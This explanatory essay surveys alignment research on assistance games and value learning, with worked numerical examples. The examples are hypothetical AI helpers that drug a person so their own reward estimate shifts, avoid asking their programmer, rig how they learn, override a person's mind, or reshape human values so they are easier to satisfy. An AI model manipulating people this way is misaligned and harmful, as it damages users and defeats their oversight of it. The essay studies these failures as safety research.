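A learner that only watches Ana can be wrong about her without affecting her. Once it starts serving her breakfast, its guesses influence what she eats, and her meals may influence what she says, does and eventually wants.

Researchers usually model this situation as an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines this as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment to maximise a shared reward function, drawn at the start from a known distribution. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the standard assumption that the person knows the reward function and the assistant doesn't. It also notes that the person cares what the assistant believes, because those beliefs affect what the assistant does. For example, Ana might refuse bacon she would have enjoyed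 so that the assistant doesn't bring it every day.

### The heroin example

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a helper in such a game can go badly wrong if it assumes that people know their own reward function and are noisily rational. Most people would refuse an offer of heroin, but after a few doses many would ask for more. Under the helper's assumptions, these requests are evidence that the person's reward function favours heroin, and someone who wants heroin is easy to satisfy. Armstrong concludes that drugging the person is the best plan for a helper that maximises reward as these assumptions define it.

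Rohin Shah replies that the answer depends on how the designers build the helper. In one design, an estimator updates a prior over reward functions by Bayes' rule, using the noisily rational likelihoods, and at the end scores everything that happened by its final posterior. An actor with an accurate model of the world chooses actions to get a high score. Shah agrees that this actor would give the person heroin to bias the estimator.

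In the other design, a single system both learns what the person values and acts on it. The designers find the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior, so the part that acts has no information that the part that learns lacks. Shah thinks this system might try giving someone heroin, wrongly conclude that the person loves it, and give them more. But it would not give heroin in order to produce that conclusion.

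### What conservation of expected evidence rules out

Shah's argument relies on a simple fact about Bayes' rule. Suppose the helper gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that a person wants heroin. Its choice model predicts that after one dose, a person who wants heroin asks for more with probability 0.9, and a person who doesn't asks with probability 0.1. The helper therefore expects a request with probability

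0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A request would raise the probability that the person wants heroin to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. No request would lower it to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is the probability the helper started with:

0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 = 0.1

The same holds for any hypothesis h and any observation o:

P(h | o) P(o) + P(h | not o) P(not o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not o) = P(h)

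Conservation of expected evidence means that a Bayesian can expect to learn something from a test, but can't expect the test to push a probability in a particular direction.

The actor in the two-part design can expect that if it knows something the estimator doesn't. Suppose it knows that heroin is so addictive that 95% of people ask for more after a dose, whatever they wanted before. It then expects one dose to raise the estimator's probability that the person wants heroin from 0.1 to about 0.48. If the person asks for more after each of three doses, the estimator's odds rise from 1:9 to 81:1. If a dose is worth 10 to someone who wants it and −10 to someone who doesn't, the estimator then values the three doses at about 29 in total, compared with −24 under the prior.

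A single Bayesian system that accounted for addiction would assign a probability of 0.95 to a request under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the request would leave the probability at 0.1.

The danger remains if the single system has the wrong choice model. Suppose its model leaves out addiction and assumes that an unwanted dose does a person only 1 unit of harm. Under its prior, a first dose is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, so it gives one. The person asks for more, the system's probability that the person wants the drug rises to 0.5, and the next dose looks worth 4.5. The person is becoming addicted even though the system has not rigged anything.

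Conservation of expected evidence constrains only the helper's own expectations. This helper expected a request 18% of the time but will get one 95% of the time. If it treats many people this way, its average probability will rise to 0.48, and anyone who understood addiction could have predicted that it would rise.

In a follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong considers a helper that already knows how people answer before and after heroin. If the helper has to assume that people know their own reward function, it has to find one that makes both answers correct. One candidate rewards heroin only for people who receive it before anyone asks them. Under that reward function, the best plan is to force heroin on people without asking, and no part of the helper has tricked another. Armstrong argues that being Bayesian makes this worse, because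 the helper has to explain what people would say on heroin even if it has never given anyone a dose.

Armstrong later added that he had misunderstood Shah, and they disagree less than it first appeared. Shah claimed only that the best policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning relative to that game's prior. Shah accepts that updating on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe".

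### Motivated value selection

A learner can also avoid evidence because of the values it already has. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that its programmer would answer "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it will stay evenly split and cause three deaths, for a higher expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

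Asking would be certain to move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 1, which violates conservation of expected evidence. If the programmer's answer were evidence about something already settled, an agent that could predict the answer would already have updated on it. This agent instead treats the answer as making cake the right choice. In the exchange with Shah, Armstrong warns that "start at 50-50 and go by what the programmer says" looks like a prior with an update rule but still allows rigging.

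Conservation on average isn't enough to prevent manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it reverses the rule. The probability that a white victory brings the reward is one half either way. Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes a stricter condition, under which conservation must also hold given any further fact. The chess agent fails this condition because, if the coin assigns it white, reversing the rule changes the probability from 1 to 0.

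Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the learner's actions can't change. They prove that such a process can't be rigged. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor would bring 1. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the answer. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

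Such a learner will even give up reward to get the answer it prefers. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 2. The child still asks her, because it would get 10 − 2 = 8 by asking her and only 1 by asking the father. But judged by any single reward function, asking the father would have been better by 2. The post *why we want unbiased learning processes* makes the general point that a biased learner may choose actions that are certain to be worse under every reward function it could be learning.

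A helper that defines Ana's values as whatever she says when asked is in the child's position, since it can choose when to ask and how to phrase the question. It would do better to treat her answer as evidence about values she already has, but then it needs a choice model that accounts for how her answers depend on the phrasing.

Armstrong also suggests compensating an agent for changes in its values. When it switches from one utility function to another, its designers subtract the utility it expects to achieve under the new one and add what it would have achieved under the old one. An agent that expected a utility of 3 from deaths and 1 from cake would get 1 − 1 + 3 = 3 after switching to cake, so it would have no reason to avoid the question. But the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

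### When overriding the person looks best

A helper can obey conservation of expected evidence and still decide to take control of someone's mind. In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann give the helper two options. It can leave the person alone, or it can override them by replacing their policy with the best policy for another reward function, Rᵃ, which the helper chooses. It might do this with drugs or brain surgery.

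The helper considers two hypotheses about the person's reward function. Under the ordinary hypothesis, it is R whatever the helper does. Under the "twisted" hypothesis, which has a small probability ε, it is R if the helper leaves the person alone and Rᵃ if the helper overrides them. Observation can't reduce ε, because both hypotheses can predict the same behaviour. An overridden person is rationally pursuing Rᵃ under the twisted hypothesis, but has lost the ability to pursue R under the ordinary one.

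Leaving a fully rational person alone achieves the best possible value of R on both hypotheses. Overriding them has an expected value of

ε × (value of the new policy under Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) × (value of the new policy under R)

Suppose Ana can get a reward of at most 1 a day for 100 days. Her aims conflict, so the best she can do is 50. The helper could make her want, above all, to wear a green hat, while otherwise living almost as before. Her new life would score 100 under Rᵃ and 49.8 under R. With ε = 0.01, overriding her is worth

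0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3

This is more than 50, so the helper overrides her, although it is 99% sure that this makes her worse off.

The limit on daily rewards keeps the expected harm small. If the hat reduced Ana's score under R to 49, overriding her would be worth only 49.5, and the helper would leave her alone. Without a limit, the reward under Rᵃ could be a million, and a 1% chance of a million would outweigh the ruin of her life. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous reward in heaven justifies any earthly sacrifice.

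If Ana isn't fully rational, the helper has a reason to change her even without the twisted hypothesis. Suppose her mistakes reduce her score to 40 when the helper leaves her alone. Turning her into a perfect maximiser of R would raise it to 50, even with ε at zero. Others had argued that a robot serving people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, because such a robot would take control away from the person.

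An obvious objection is that R omits how much most people would hate to have their minds overridden, even for their own good. If including this lowers the override's value to Ana by 12 points, to 38, the helper leaves her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination or "mental integrity". They define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their policy has high regret under R. By that definition, failing to make Ana perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. Whether a helper respects her may therefore depend on whether its candidate value systems include her attitude to other people changing her.

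### Whose judgement counts

An assistance game normally keeps the reward function fixed, but people's values change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preference to differ from round to round and scores each round by that round's preference. If the helper can influence the person's next preference, someone has to decide whether this is the right way to score the rounds.

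Armstrong's follow-up describes a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries. The helper knows that after a few tries they would become the person's favourite food. Most of us wouldn't mind if it gently argued for trying them. But a person could also refuse heroin before trying it and be enthusiastic afterwards, and a helper that encouraged this would be objectionable. So would a helper that prevented all changes of taste. Armstrong concludes that designers have to build our judgements about such cases into the choice model. Shah agrees that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" this challenge.

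*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the person's reward function as part of the state, so an action can change it. In its example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the system stopped, he would return to his original view. The table shows how the best policy depends on which evaluation counts.

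| Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it has at least three steps | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores the earlier Bob |
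| Bob's as it would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond how they would have changed anyway |
| Every possible Bob's | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Using the initial preference doesn't even prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek dreams of being a poet but hasn't tried it. A system that serves this wish encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life, which he values at −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him.

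Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. They also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers. Bob's figures might equally describe a child who dreads piano lessons and comes to love them, so a designer can't tell from the numbers which Bob to listen to.

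### Endorsement at a chosen time

*Constructive Alignment* sides mainly with the later person but adds limits on how the helper may get there. Its reflective endorsement constraint permits a course of events τ only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here θ_T is the person's preferences at a chosen time T, and D measures how dissatisfied they are with τ, judged by those preferences. This ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate, not the probability it stood for in the override example.

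The verdict can depend heavily on the horizon T. Suppose Ana's helper stops buying bacon and the tolerance is 0.3. After a month she misses it badly and her dissatisfaction is 0.6, so the plan fails. After a year she has lost the taste for it and is glad, and her dissatisfaction is 0.1, so the plan passes. A plan that gave someone heroin might do the reverse, passing after a week, when the user is enthusiastic, and failing after five years, when the user is bitter. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the constraint depends on the horizon, and mentions requiring endorsement over a period or discounting later regret as alternatives. Neither considers whether the person would have endorsed the change before the helper arrived.

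A separate constraint, bounded influence, limits how far the person's expected preferences can differ from what they would have been under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. It limits both the gap at any one time and the total of the gaps over time. Suppose Ana's liking for bacon would have stayed at 0.6 under the baseline policy, but with the helper it falls to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 over four weeks. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 1.0.

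*Constructive Alignment* presents the second limit as a restriction on the speed of change, but the formula restricts how far the person can get from the baseline. With a limit of 0.25, Ana's plan fails in the third week, although her taste changes by only 0.1 a week. A slower plan that changed her taste by the same total amount would fail too. Limiting how much the distance from the baseline grows each week would fit the stated purpose better.

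Neither limit can distinguish strawberries from heroin if both change a person's preferences by the same amount at the same speed. Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Helping someone already addicted to heroin quit would count as influence, and *Constructive Alignment* grants that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate in such cases.

### Values that are easy to change

These difficulties grow with the learner's power. A very capable AI system might aim to improve the world according to human values, whatever those turn out to be. It would discover that people's values come partly from their genes and partly from their upbringing, education and culture, and that it can influence the last three. The mutable values problem is that the system could then lead people to values that are easier to satisfy, instead of satisfying the values they already have.

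A system whose goal is to serve human values can change those values without changing its goal. People sometimes argue that an intelligent agent will protect its goal from change, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, but that would not stop the system from changing people's values.

Telling the system not to influence anyone's values won't work, because no upbringing is neutral and even chess programs have changed how people think about chess. Designers could instead have the system follow the values people held just before it existed. Those people left plenty of records, but they had barely considered the technologies that came later, and their descendants might not want to inherit their prejudices. Averaging people's values over a long period would only slow their drift.

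A ban on methods that plainly damage people, such as terror or addiction, would exclude some of the worst cases but still allow a wide range of gentler influence. Genetic engineering and brain implants could widen that range until a system could give people almost any desire and make them wholeheartedly approve of having it. Asking those people whether they endorsed their values would then not be a check on the system, because the system would have produced their answers too.
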